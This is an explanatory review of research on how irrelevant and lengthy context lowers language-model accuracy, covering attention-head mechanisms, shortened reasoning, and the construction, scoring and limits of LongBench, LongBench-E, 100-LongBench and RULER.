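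The effect extends to whole sentences. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put a true sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in, and found that 26 models became more likely to repeat the sentence. When the researchers switched off 2% to 4% of the attention heads in six models, the effect roughly halved. On average, the added sentence cut accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the heads raised it to 64.5%.

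Individual models differed widely from that average. The instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.8% to 77.7% and recovered to 82.2%. The base version of Gemma-2-9B fell from 61.5% to 7.8% and recovered only to 9.3%. Entrainment may therefore explain most of the small loss in the instruction-trained model, but something else must explain most of the much larger loss in the base model.

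Studies of how model size affects entrainment have found mixed results. Liu and Chu found that the tendency to repeat a sentence weakened with size in four model families. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) examined single words in two older families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. As size increased, entrainment weakened for related and contradicting contexts but grew for irrelevant and random ones.

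### The intrusion pathway

Entrainment makes a wrong word more likely, but it doesn't explain why the right word's logit falls, as it did for "Berlin" after "Computers are useful". Kukreja and colleagues traced this fall through the network.

For each position in the prompt, a model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information from one position to another, while small networks called MLPs work on each position separately. After the final layer, the model turns the list at the last position into a logit for every possible next token. Irrelevant text can therefore affect the next token only by changing what reaches the last position.

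Kukreja and colleagues studied five open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL). They compared each question alone with the same question placed after either an irrelevant sentence of about 12 tokens or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens. Some questions asked for facts, and others asked who received an object in a short story.

The interference begins at the irrelevant words rather than at the subject of the question. MLPs normally add associated information at a word such as "Germany", and they added almost the same amount there when the prompt included the irrelevant sentence. But they also added associated information at "Computers", a word in that sentence. Certain attention heads, which Kukreja and colleagues call parroting heads, then copied content from the irrelevant words to the last position. When the researchers replaced one word in the added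 text and held the attention weights fixed, the copied content changed to match the new word.

Other heads in the middle layers attend to possible answers of the right type, such as a city when the question asks for a capital. These heads gave the irrelevant text only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for an answer stated in the context. The model thus did not treat "Computers" as a candidate answer, but its support for "Berlin" still fell.

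To find where the support was lost, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

intrusion score = average of (attention on the added text × drop in the head's contribution to the right answer's logit)

A head's score for an example is the share of its attention on the added text, measured from the last position, multiplied by the drop in its contribution. The drop counts as zero if the contribution rises. If a head puts 30% of its attention on the added text and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.8 to 0.5, its score for that example is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The highest-scoring heads are the intrusion heads, and most of them are in the last third of the network.

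Each head's output can be split into the part that comes from the added text and the part that comes from everything else. The added text directly supplied much of the extra support for words such as "computers", but it directly took away very little support for the right answer. That support fell because the heads drew less of it from the question. In GPT-2 XL, the selected heads' contribution to the right answer fell by 2.95, and only 0.04 of that came directly from the added text. These heads had moved 9 to 25 percentage points of their attention onto the irrelevant sentence. This looks like dilution in a few heads, even though the added text was only a dozen tokens long.

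None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B was among the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities. This is weak evidence that the two groups are separate, since two unrelated sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average. Their locations are better evidence, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

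Kukreja and colleagues then tried two ways to recover the lost accuracy. In the first, they blocked about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of all heads, from attending to the context when the model predicts the next token, which moves the heads' attention back to the question. In the second, they replaced the residual stream at the last position, late in the network, with the one from a run without the irrelevant text. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each method recovered on four tasks, including the arithmetic problems of GSM-IC.

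| Task | Ten heads blocked | Last position replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 97.6% |

The 97.6% figure is less informative than it sounds. In Llama, the replacement happens just before the last two of 32 layers, when the next token is mostly determined, so it comes close to copying the answer from the clean run. The method also requires a version of the prompt without the irrelevant text, and anyone who has that version could use it instead.

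Blocking ten heads is the stronger result because the researchers chose the heads using simple factual questions, and blocking the same heads also helped on four other tasks. But the gains are uneven. With eight irrelevant paragraphs on HotpotQA, blocking raised Llama's accuracy from 18% to 47%, but with four it had no effect. On PubMedQA, the recovery falls from 63.3% to 45.3% when the comparison includes only the conditions in which the researchers tested every method. Blocking can also cut off useful text. When the prompt for a factual question contained both the answer and an irrelevant sentence, blocking the heads from the whole context lowered the probability of the right answer in three of the five models.

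The models tested date from 2019 to 2024, and the larger ones (32 to 72 billion parameters) were tested only with the replacement method. The drop in the correct answer's logit levelled off at about 50 tokens of added text, and in Qwen2.5-7B the short irrelevant sentences raised that logit on average. Intrusion can explain why a few words matter, but because its effect levels off at about 50 tokens, it can't by itself explain why accuracy keeps falling as a prompt grows to 100,000 tokens.

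### Shorter reasoning

Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which reduces the effect of irrelevant text in many tests. But irrelevant text can also make them reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, presented alone and after a long excerpt from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
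|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Every model reasoned less and got fewer problems right. Gemini 3 Flash Preview cut its reasoning the most, by 74%, on science questions with an unrelated question and answer earlier in the conversation. Its accuracy there fell by only 0.9 points, so much of the lost reasoning was evidently unnecessary. In a further test of two of the models, accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems.

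The models did not seem confused by the plays. In their reasoning, they mentioned the text briefly, if at all, and dismissed it as irrelevant. The added text mainly shortened the reasoning that came after they had found a possible answer. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning after the first candidate answer was 36.1% shorter with the added text, while the reasoning up to that answer was 12.4% shorter.

Rodionov and colleagues showed that the context itself caused the early stopping. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model continue from the same point with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000. The word "Wait", which often begins a self-check, appeared in 11% of the continuations with no added text and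 5% with 16,000 tokens. The model also reported higher confidence in the same partial solution when the prompt included Shakespeare.

Making the models reason longer only partly restored their accuracy. When the researchers added a sentence telling Gemma to check everything again, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt, and to 71.8% with the plays removed. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text, after which its reasoning was nearly as long with such text as without it. The added text still lowered its accuracy on easier mathematics problems from 96.1% to 93.8%. Irrelevant text must therefore make reasoning less effective as well as shorter.

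*ConPress* (2026) found the same shortening in two small reasoning models, which spent fewer tokens on a question when the prompt contained a second one, and fewer still as the number of questions grew. Neither paper explains what inside the model causes this, and Rodionov and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not.

### Which account fits which experiment

Intrusion is the best-supported explanation for GSM-IC, because blocking the intrusion heads recovered more than half of the lost performance on that test. Dilution by length can't be the cause, since one extra sentence adds too few tokens. Intrusion doesn't obviously explain why on-topic sentences did more harm than off-topic ones. With on-topic sentences, the model sometimes used the wrong number in its calculation, as with the shampoo that lasted ten months, which is a mistake about what the sentence means.

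The pseudo-word experiments are harder to explain by intrusion. Copying a string like "grfogdm" would not produce a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Weaker support for the right answer could change the model's choice when the options are close, and an effect that levels off at about 50 tokens would fit gpt-5.5, whose worst losses stopped growing after 100. But intrusion predicts mostly losses, whereas many questions improved. In the arithmetic example from gpt-5.4, the model corrected its mistake only without the pseudo-words, which looks more like a failure to check its work than intrusion.

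Dilution by competing tokens fits the secret-code tests, in which contradictions drew attention from the evidence and neutral text did little harm. It may also fit Chroma's finding that accuracy fell faster with length when the needle was less similar to the question. In the softmax example, lowering the evidence's score from 5 to 3 would cut its weight among 100 other tokens from 0.60 to 0.17. Chroma could not check this explanation because most of the models it tested were closed.

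None of these accounts explains the losses that Du and colleagues found with masked filler. Liu repeated the test and added a comparison the original lacked, with the same filler left visible. Qwen2.5-1.5B found nearly every code when it could see 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but only 48% to 54% when that filler was masked. This is further evidence that the gap in position numbers lowers accuracy by itself. Whitespace was also a poor substitute for neutral text. On MMLU questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of whitespace.

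The evidence that these mechanisms cause losses at around 100,000 tokens in current commercial models is indirect. Researchers have measured dilution at that length only in small open models, and have studied the attention heads behind entrainment and intrusion only in short prompts. Shortened reasoning is the only effect outsiders can observe in a closed model, by counting its reasoning tokens. It could help explain why agents gave up early in long searches, but Xia and colleagues did not test for it.

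## How LongBench is built and what its scores show

Most of the experiments described so far change one property of a prompt at a time. LongBench is instead a fixed set of tasks whose scores let researchers compare models and methods. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) presented it as the first benchmark to test long contexts with many kinds of task in both English and Chinese. Bai and colleagues (2024) published the paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

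In 2023, most models could handle only a few thousand tokens. Researchers often tested models on longer inputs by measuring how well they predicted the next word or retrieved a planted fact. Bai and colleagues argued that neither method necessarily shows how well a model does on real tasks. Later experiments by Levy and colleagues support this argument for next-word prediction.

### The six categories

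LongBench has 4,750 items in 21 datasets. Six datasets come directly from earlier research, ten are adapted from it, and five are new. Each item has a long context, a short input (usually a question) and one or more reference answers. The table shows a typical item from each of the six categories.

| Category | Datasets | Items | Typical item | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document questions | 4 | 750 | A novel or film script, and a question about a character | F1 |
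| Multi-document questions | 4 | 800 | A set of Wikipedia pages, and the question where the director of the film *Requiem for Dominic* was born (Temesvár) | F1 or ROUGE-L |
| Summarization | 4 | 800 | A US government report to summarize in one page | ROUGE-L |
| Few-shot learning | 4 | 800 | 100 to 600 questions labelled by type, and a new question to label | Accuracy, F1 or ROUGE-L |
| Synthetic tasks | 3 | 600 | 30 Wikipedia paragraphs and a summary of one of them, which the model has to identify | Accuracy |
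| Code completion | 2 | 1,000 | The first part of a program file, whose next line the model has to write | Edit similarity |

LongBench's English items average 6,711 words and its Chinese items 13,386 characters. The English average includes code items, which are shorter, and would be about 8,160 words without them. Average length by dataset ranges from 1,235 words (code from a single file) to 18,409 words (the novels and film scripts of NarrativeQA). The longest item has about 65,000 tokens, so a context window of one million tokens could hold 15 items of that length.

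LongBench's task categories differ in how much of the context is relevant. A question about a novel may depend on a few sentences, while a summary of a report depends on all of it. In TREC, the question-labelling task, every labelled example may help, so a longer prompt contains more useful text. PassageCount, a synthetic task, repeats some paragraphs at random and asks how many different ones there are, so a model has to read everything to answer. LongBench therefore doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevant text, although the question-answering categories come close.

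### How a multi-document item is put together

Three of the four multi-document datasets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) adapt existing sets of questions about Wikipedia. In the original sets, each question comes with two to four paragraphs that hold the evidence and several distracting ones. Bai and colleagues lengthened these items in four steps:

1. Replace each paragraph with the whole Wikipedia passage it comes from.
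2. Put the passages that contain evidence into the context.
3. Add distracting passages until the context reaches a maximum length.
4. Shuffle all the passages.

To answer the question about *Requiem for Dominic*, the model must find who directed it and where that director was born. The two facts can be thousands of words apart, in either order.

This procedure lowers information density in two ways: it adds distracting passages, and the passages that contain the evidence also include other text. If a HotpotQA question depends on two paragraphs of 100 words each, evidence makes up about 2% of an average item, which has 9,151 words. The maximum length was apparently around 16,000 tokens, since the longest items in all three datasets are just over that. MuSiQue items average 15,600 tokens, so most of them are close to the maximum.

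DuReader, the Chinese multi-document set, combines documents related to the question with arbitrarily chosen ones, for a total of 20. Its contexts therefore mix distractors with irrelevant text, and the scores don't show which of the two lowered performance more.

For the two MultiFieldQA datasets, one in English and one in Chinese, three PhD students wrote new questions about legal documents, government reports, academic papers and other texts. They were told to place the evidence as randomly as possible within the documents, so that a model couldn't do well by attending only to the beginning and end.

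### How the scoring works

A program scores each reply by comparing it with the reference answer. Bai and colleagues chose automatic scoring because using human markers or a second model as judge would have made long tests more expensive.

Most of the question-answering datasets use F1, which counts the words that the reply and the reference have in common. The program first puts both in lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Then it calculates

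precision = shared words ÷ words in the reply

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". The reply "Paris" has an F1 of 1. The reply "the city of Paris" has three words after the article is removed, so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.5. A correct 20-word sentence that mentions Paris once has a precision of 1/20 and an F1 of about 0.1. A wrong answer can score higher. If the reference is "12 May 1932", the reply "14 May 1932" matches two of the three words and has an F1 of 0.67.

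LongBench scores summaries with ROUGE-L, which works like F1 but counts only the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "the agency should publish its data", the summary "the agency should not publish its data" scores 0.92 despite meaning the opposite, because it contains all six reference words in order.

For code, edit similarity is higher when fewer characters would have to change to turn the model's line into the right one. If the right line is "return x" and the model writes "return y", the score is 0.88, even though the program would no longer work.

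Accuracy is simpler, but it allows partial credit. The scoring program gives half a point to a reply that names two categories or two paragraph numbers if one of the two is correct.

Longer replies tend to score lower on these metrics, so the prompts include an instruction to give only the answer. The test also cuts replies off at 32 tokens for HotpotQA and 512 for summaries. A model that wrote out its reasoning first would reach the HotpotQA limit before it answered.

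Bai and colleagues acknowledge that F1 and ROUGE-L may not reflect the quality of a reply and may underrate models that write at length. Using a model as judge would reduce this problem but has biases of its own. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores depend on a model's ability to follow instructions as well as its ability to handle long text. For example, a model that finds the right city but puts it in a conversational sentence loses most of its points.

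### The average and the results of 2023

The overall score is a macro-average. It averages the datasets within each category, then averages the six categories, so each category counts for one-sixth however many items it has. The table shows the 2023 results in percent. A number followed by "k" at the end of a model's name is its context window in thousands of tokens.

| Model | Single-document | Multi-document | Summaries | Few-shot | Synthetic | Code | Overall |
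|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 45.1 | 36.2 | 23.9 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 44.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 37.6 | 34.7 | 24.8 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.7 | 41.4 |
| LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k | 28.8 | 20.3 | 22.5 | 50.8 | 13.0 | 54.1 | 31.6 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k | 31.8 | 18.8 | 23.2 | 56.8 | 5.3 | 47.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 21.7 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 49.9 | 4.1 | 48.1 | 26.8 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 25.6 | 16.2 | 21.0 | 41.3 | 4.0 | 46.1 | 25.7 |
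| XGen-7B-8k | 22.1 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 47.3 | 4.7 | 38.6 | 25.0 |
| InternLM-7B-8k | 21.4 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 41.6 | 3.3 | 36.4 | 22.6 |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a much larger commercial model, scored highest, but the six-billion-parameter ChatGLM2-6B-32k was close behind. Its developers made it by training ChatGLM2-6B further on longer inputs, and it scored 41.4 overall, compared with 25.7 for the original.

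Much of the difference between models comes from the synthetic tasks, where scores range from 3.3 to 51.0, compared with 15.2 to 24.8 for summarization. ChatGLM2-6B-32k beat Vicuna by 10.9 points overall, and about 7 of those points came from the synthetic tasks, which make up 600 of the 4,750 items. Bai and colleagues wrote that the synthetic tasks may dominate a ranking by overall average, and that ROUGE-L and edit similarity may not be sensitive enough to separate strong models from weak ones. They recommended comparing models category by category.

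Language also affects the average. Llama2-7B averaged 31.0 on the English tasks and 14.3 on the Chinese ones, with the code tasks included in both averages. It scored 0.2 on Chinese meeting summaries, which suggests that it wrote them in English, since English summaries would share almost no words with the Chinese references.

Small differences between scores in different papers may come from the test setup. LOOM-Scope's *LongBench*, the documentation page for a tool that runs many benchmarks, describes a repeat of the test on ChatGLM2-6B that gave an overall score of 24.9 instead of 25.7 and a few-shot score of 38.2 instead of 41.3. A gap of about a point between two models tested by different groups is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The whole benchmark took four hours on one A100 GPU, which helps explain its popularity with small research groups.

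### Inputs that do not fit

Many LongBench items were too long for the models of 2023. When an input exceeded a model's window of *M* tokens, Bai and colleagues kept the first *M*/2 and last *M*/2 tokens and removed the middle, because the instructions and the question usually come at the beginning or the end.

An average HotpotQA item has about 12,800 tokens, so a model with a window of 4,096 tokens received about 32% of it. The passages are in random order, so a given piece of evidence had about a 32% chance of remaining in the prompt. If a question needs two pieces and their positions are independent, both remained in about 10% of cases. For such a model, a low HotpotQA score mostly shows that the evidence was missing from the prompt.

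To test the benchmark itself, Bai and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, ChatGLM2-6B-32k and Vicuna with inputs cut to 4,000 tokens, to 8,000 tokens, and to each model's full window. GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM2 scored higher when they received more of the text. The extra text wouldn't have helped if the beginnings and ends of the items had been enough, so at least some items require the middle.

LongBench doesn't report a similar gain for Vicuna, which had a 16,000-token context window. The test is weak evidence about the effect of irrelevant text, because each cut to the prompt removed relevant text too.

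### Answers without the documents

Models may have seen LongBench's documents in training, especially the Wikipedia pages. To find out how much this matters, Bai and colleagues tested three models on the eight question-answering datasets without giving them the documents. The table shows the models' scores without and with the documents, in percent.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5, without | GPT-3.5, with | Llama2-7B, without | Llama2-7B, with | ChatGLM2-32k, without | ChatGLM2-32k, with |
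|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 4.7 | 23.6 | 7.9 | 18.7 | 8.9 | 21.1 |
| Qasper | 12.4 | 43.3 | 12.5 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 31.5 |
| MultiFieldQA (English) | 15.7 | 52.3 | 16.4 | 36.8 | 12.5 | 46.2 |
| MultiFieldQA (Chinese) | 10.9 | 61.2 | 5.1 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 51.6 |
| HotpotQA | 31.7 | 51.6 | 25.5 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 45.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.9 | 37.7 | 28.2 | 32.8 | 19.9 | 34.0 |
| MuSiQue | 15.0 | 26.9 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 21.9 |
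| DuReader | 17.1 | 28.7 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 37.6 |

Llama2-7B scored 25.5 on HotpotQA without the documents and 25.4 with them, so it apparently got nothing from them. The 25.4 alone would overstate how well it understood what it read. Truncation probably explains much of the lack of improvement. On the English MultiFieldQA, whose items are about half as long and so lose less text to truncation, Llama2's score rose by 20.4 points when it got the document.

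GPT-3.5 scored only 8.8 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA with the documents than without them. Many of the dataset's questions can be guessed, such as whether two films come from the same country or which of two people was born first. A score without the documents therefore includes lucky guesses as well as memorized facts.

Bai and colleagues suggest using the difference between a model's scores with and without the documents as another measure of how well it understands long text. The top two models are closer on this measure. Averaged over the eight datasets, GPT-3.5 beat ChatGLM2-32k by 4.6 points (40.7 to 36.1) when both had the documents, but its gain from the documents was only 2.2 points larger (23.6 to 21.4). The difference is an imperfect measure too, because it doesn't increase when a model reads a passage correctly but already knew the answer.

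Newer models can answer more of the questions from memory. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on LongBench questions, counting only exact matches with the reference answer. GPT-4o correctly answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions without the documents and 69% with them. The small Qwen3-8B correctly answered 28% without them and 64% with them. On MuSiQue, whose questions were designed to prevent shortcuts, GPT-4o correctly answered 27% without the documents, and the other models between 7% and 17%.

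Fang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions so that the original answer should no longer be correct. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten HotpotQA questions, and DeepSeek-V3 to 13%. They then changed the evidence in the documents to contradict what models were likely to have learned in training, replacing "Dubai" with "Mars" in one example. Most models' scores fell, and DeepSeek-V3's fell by 30% on HotpotQA.

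Not all of that drop reflects memorization. A model may reject a claim that conflicts with what it learned in training, as models often did with the contradicting passages in *MisleadQA*, and implausible substitutes make rejection more likely. When Fang and colleagues used random replacement answers instead of ones chosen to conflict with the model's training, scores fell less. In *LV-Eval* (2024), another long-context benchmark, annotators take a similar approach by hand, replacing key words throughout the text and then checking the result for conflicts.

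### What LongBench-E can show about length

LongBench's datasets differ in both length and task, so a score difference between a long dataset and a short one is weak evidence of the effect of length. Bai and colleagues therefore built a second version, LongBench-E, from 13 of the datasets. They grouped the items of each dataset by length (under 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000, and over 8,000) and took up to 100 from each group. The table shows the macro-averages in percent.

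| Model | Under 4,000 words | 4,000 to 8,000 | Over 8,000 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 51.5 | 47.4 | 42.4 | −9.1 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 44.2 | 43.4 | 43.1 | −1.1 |
| LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k | 36.9 | 35.3 | 34.5 | −2.4 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k | 37.3 | 32.3 | 29.6 | −7.7 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 35.9 | 30.5 | 29.6 | −6.3 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 33.1 | 28.5 | 25.5 | −7.6 |
| XGen-7B-8k | 32.6 | 27.5 | 27.4 | −5.2 |
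| InternLM-7B-8k | 30.4 | 23.0 | 23.2 | −7.2 |

Bai and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k lost 17% of its score between the shortest and longest groups, LongChat 7% and ChatGLM2-6B-32k 4%, though the scores in the table give 2.5% for ChatGLM2-6B-32k. They argue that a steeper drop indicates a weaker ability to handle long contexts. By this measure, GPT-3.5, the best model overall, would be among the worst at handling length.

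The slope has other causes too. Most of the models often received items with the middle removed, and the only two with windows of 32,000 tokens lost the least. The code datasets have about 2.5 tokens per word, so 8,000 words of code come to about 20,000 tokens, more than GPT-3.5 could accept. Between the shortest and longest groups, GPT-3.5's scores on the two code datasets fell by 11.0 and 9.6 points, while those of ChatGLM2-6B-32k rose slightly. But the code tasks account for only 1.7 of the 9.1 points GPT-3.5 lost.

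The items also change between groups. In TREC, a longer prompt contains more labelled examples, and seven of the eight models scored higher in the longest group than in the shortest. GPT-3.5 rose from 57.7 to 75.3. In PassageCount, a longer prompt has more paragraphs to compare, which makes the task harder, and GPT-3.5 fell from 9.8 to 1.1. Neither change in score shows how well a model performs on a longer version of the same problem.

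Some of the longest groups are very small. The English MultiFieldQA has only 13 items over 8,000 words, and Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, has 24. The macro-average gives each dataset equal weight regardless of size, so one more correct answer among those 13 raises a model's overall score for the longest group by 0.6 points. ChatGLM2-6B-32k scored 45.0 on the short MultiFieldQA items and 57.4 on the 13 long ones. If it had scored 45.0 on both, its overall loss would have been 2.1 points instead of 1.1.

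The best evidence of a real length effect in LongBench-E comes from matching a summary to one of 30 paragraphs. The number of paragraphs is fixed, so prompts get longer only because the paragraphs do, and even the longest prompts fit into a 16,000-token window. As prompts got longer, GPT-3.5 fell from 99.0% to 66.7%, while ChatGLM2-6B-32k fell from 85.0% to 81.0%. LongBench-E can't show how much of GPT-3.5's overall drop is due to length.

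Later benchmarks have the same problem. *LooGLE v2* (2025), with inputs of 16,000 to two million tokens, lists as a limitation that average length differs between its tasks, so score differences between lengths may partly reflect differences between tasks.

*100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by keeping the question fixed, as FLenQA does. It takes one document with a question, adds other documents of the same kind until the context reaches a chosen length, and shuffles them. The documents come from LongBench and other sources. It also discards questions that a model can answer without any context.

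Yang and colleagues also separate a model's general ability from its ability to cope with length. Base ability is its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and for any longer length they calculate

LongScore = (score at that length − base ability) ÷ base ability

A model that scores 60 on short inputs and 45 on long ones has a LongScore of −25%. The table shows scores for four models, averaged over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

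| Model | Base ability | Average score on long inputs | Average LongScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8 |

The Qwen models have the highest scores on long inputs, but Llama-3.1-8B loses the smallest share of its performance. Context window size may explain part of this, since Llama-3.1-8B supports 128,000 tokens, while the Qwen models support 32,000 and needed an extension method for the longest inputs.

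LongScore is useful for comparing ways of extending a model's context window but a poor guide for choosing a model. Llama-3.2-1B has a better LongScore than either Qwen model but scores only half as much on long inputs. Like Chroma's needle tests, 100-LongBench doesn't fully separate length from relevance, because the added documents are the same kind as the one with the answer.

### How researchers use LongBench now

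LongBench no longer tests current models well on long contexts. *Flora* (2025) calls it inadequate for models that can handle more than 20,000 words. *SWAA* (2025), a paper on making attention more efficient, describes it as "classic and widely used" but does not use it because most of its inputs have fewer than 16,000 tokens, its tasks are too easy and its data are old enough to have leaked into training. The benchmark's successor, *LongBench v2* (2024), has much longer items, with a median of 54,000 words.

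LongBench remains common in research on making models cheaper to run. As a model reads a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which attention reuses for every token of the answer. This store, the KV cache, grows with the prompt. Researchers who compress it use LongBench to measure how much accuracy they lose, because it offers real documents of moderate length in many tasks.

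*Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) runs all of LongBench on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B while removing between 10% and 90% of the cache. *AnchorKV* (2026) tests models of up to 70 billion parameters and uses LongBench alongside the synthetic tasks of RULER, because real documents contain less redundancy for a compression method to exploit. Other papers use LongBench to test methods that shorten the prompt itself. In *PC-SubMax* (2026), three methods that each keep 20% of the tokens score 40.9, 28.1 and 25.9 on LongBench. Bai and colleagues had already tried shortening the context with retrieval and summaries in 2023, which helped mainly the weakest model.

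Leaked answers matter less in these comparisons because the model is the same before and after compression, but they can still hide part of the damage that compression does. In tests by Fang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered 64% of the HotpotQA questions with the documents and 28% without them. A compression method that destroyed all the information in the documents could therefore keep more than two-fifths of the model's score.

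Short items can also make a compression method look better than it is. Yang and colleagues point out that many methods keep a fixed number of tokens, which may exceed the length of the input. The average item in MultiNews, a set of news articles to summarize, has about 2,600 tokens, so a method that keeps 4,000 would leave most of that dataset uncompressed. The average over LongBench would then mix compressed and uncompressed results.

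Papers also differ in which parts of LongBench they report. *DeferKV* (2026) reports on 16 of the datasets. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) leaves out the synthetic tasks, because RULER already covers them, and averages over the remaining tasks instead of over the categories. The choice of tasks can change a ranking. In 2023, LongChat beat Vicuna by 31.6 to 30.5 across all six categories, but Vicuna would have won by 35.6 to 35.3 without the synthetic tasks.

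## Benchmarks that hide known evidence in filler text

LongBench-E uses different items at different lengths, so lower scores on the longer ones may have causes other than length. Test makers can avoid this problem by writing the question and the evidence first, then hiding the evidence in any amount of other text. The same question can then appear in a prompt of 4,000 tokens and in one of a million, and the test makers know exactly which sentences a model needs. A program can also generate new items, which makes it harder for the answers to leak into training data.

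These tests use artificial tasks, which is their drawback. Depending on the test, they surround the evidence with irrelevant text, distractors or, in a few cases, more evidence. Models had reached nearly perfect scores on the basic needle test by 2025, as Chroma noted, so most current tests make the evidence harder to find, combine or count.

### RULER and its effective length

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, expanded the needle test into 13 tasks in four families.

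| Family | Tasks | Example | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | One sentence gives the "special magic number" for a certain word, and the model has to return the number | Essays, repeated sentences or other magic numbers |
| Multi-hop tracing | 1 | X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model has to name every variable equal to 12345 | Repeated sentences |
| Aggregation | 2 | A long list of words, of which the model has to name the most common | Nothing, because every word counts |
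| Question answering | 2 | A question from SQuAD or HotpotQA, with the paragraphs that answer it | Random paragraphs from the same dataset |

RULER's filler includes irrelevant essays and distractors, which are magic numbers assigned to other words. In the hardest retrieval task, the rest of the prompt consists entirely of these distractors.

Each model gets 500 items per task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. A reply counts as correct if it contains the expected words, even if it also contains others. Hsieh and colleagues average the 13 task scores at each length and compare the result with a threshold of 85.6%, the score of the small Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. A model's effective context length is the longest length at which its average passes this threshold.

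The table shows this calculation for seven of the 17 models. The last column shows what the effective length would be with a threshold of 80%.

| Model | Claimed window | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length (85.6%) | Effective length (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128K | over 128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64K | 128K |
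| GLM4 (9B) | 1M | 94.7 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 64K | 128K or more |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128K | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64K | 64K |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 128K | 96.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 | 32K | 32K |
| Llama 3 (70B), extended by GradientAI | 1M | 95.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 16K | 64K |
| LWM (7B) | 1M | 82.3 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | under 4K | 4K |

GPT-4 met the threshold at 64,000 tokens but not at 128,000, so its effective length was half its context window. The extended Llama 3 missed the threshold by 0.2 points at 32,000 tokens, so its effective length was 16,000. With a threshold of 80%, its effective length would have been 64,000 tokens.

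Effective length also reflects a model's general ability, as well as how much its score drops as prompts get longer. LWM lost 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens and Qwen2 lost 43, but LWM has the shorter effective length because it was already below the threshold at 4,000 tokens. The result also depends on the mix of tasks. Eight of the 13 are retrieval, so a model that does those perfectly needs an average of only 63% on the other five to pass.

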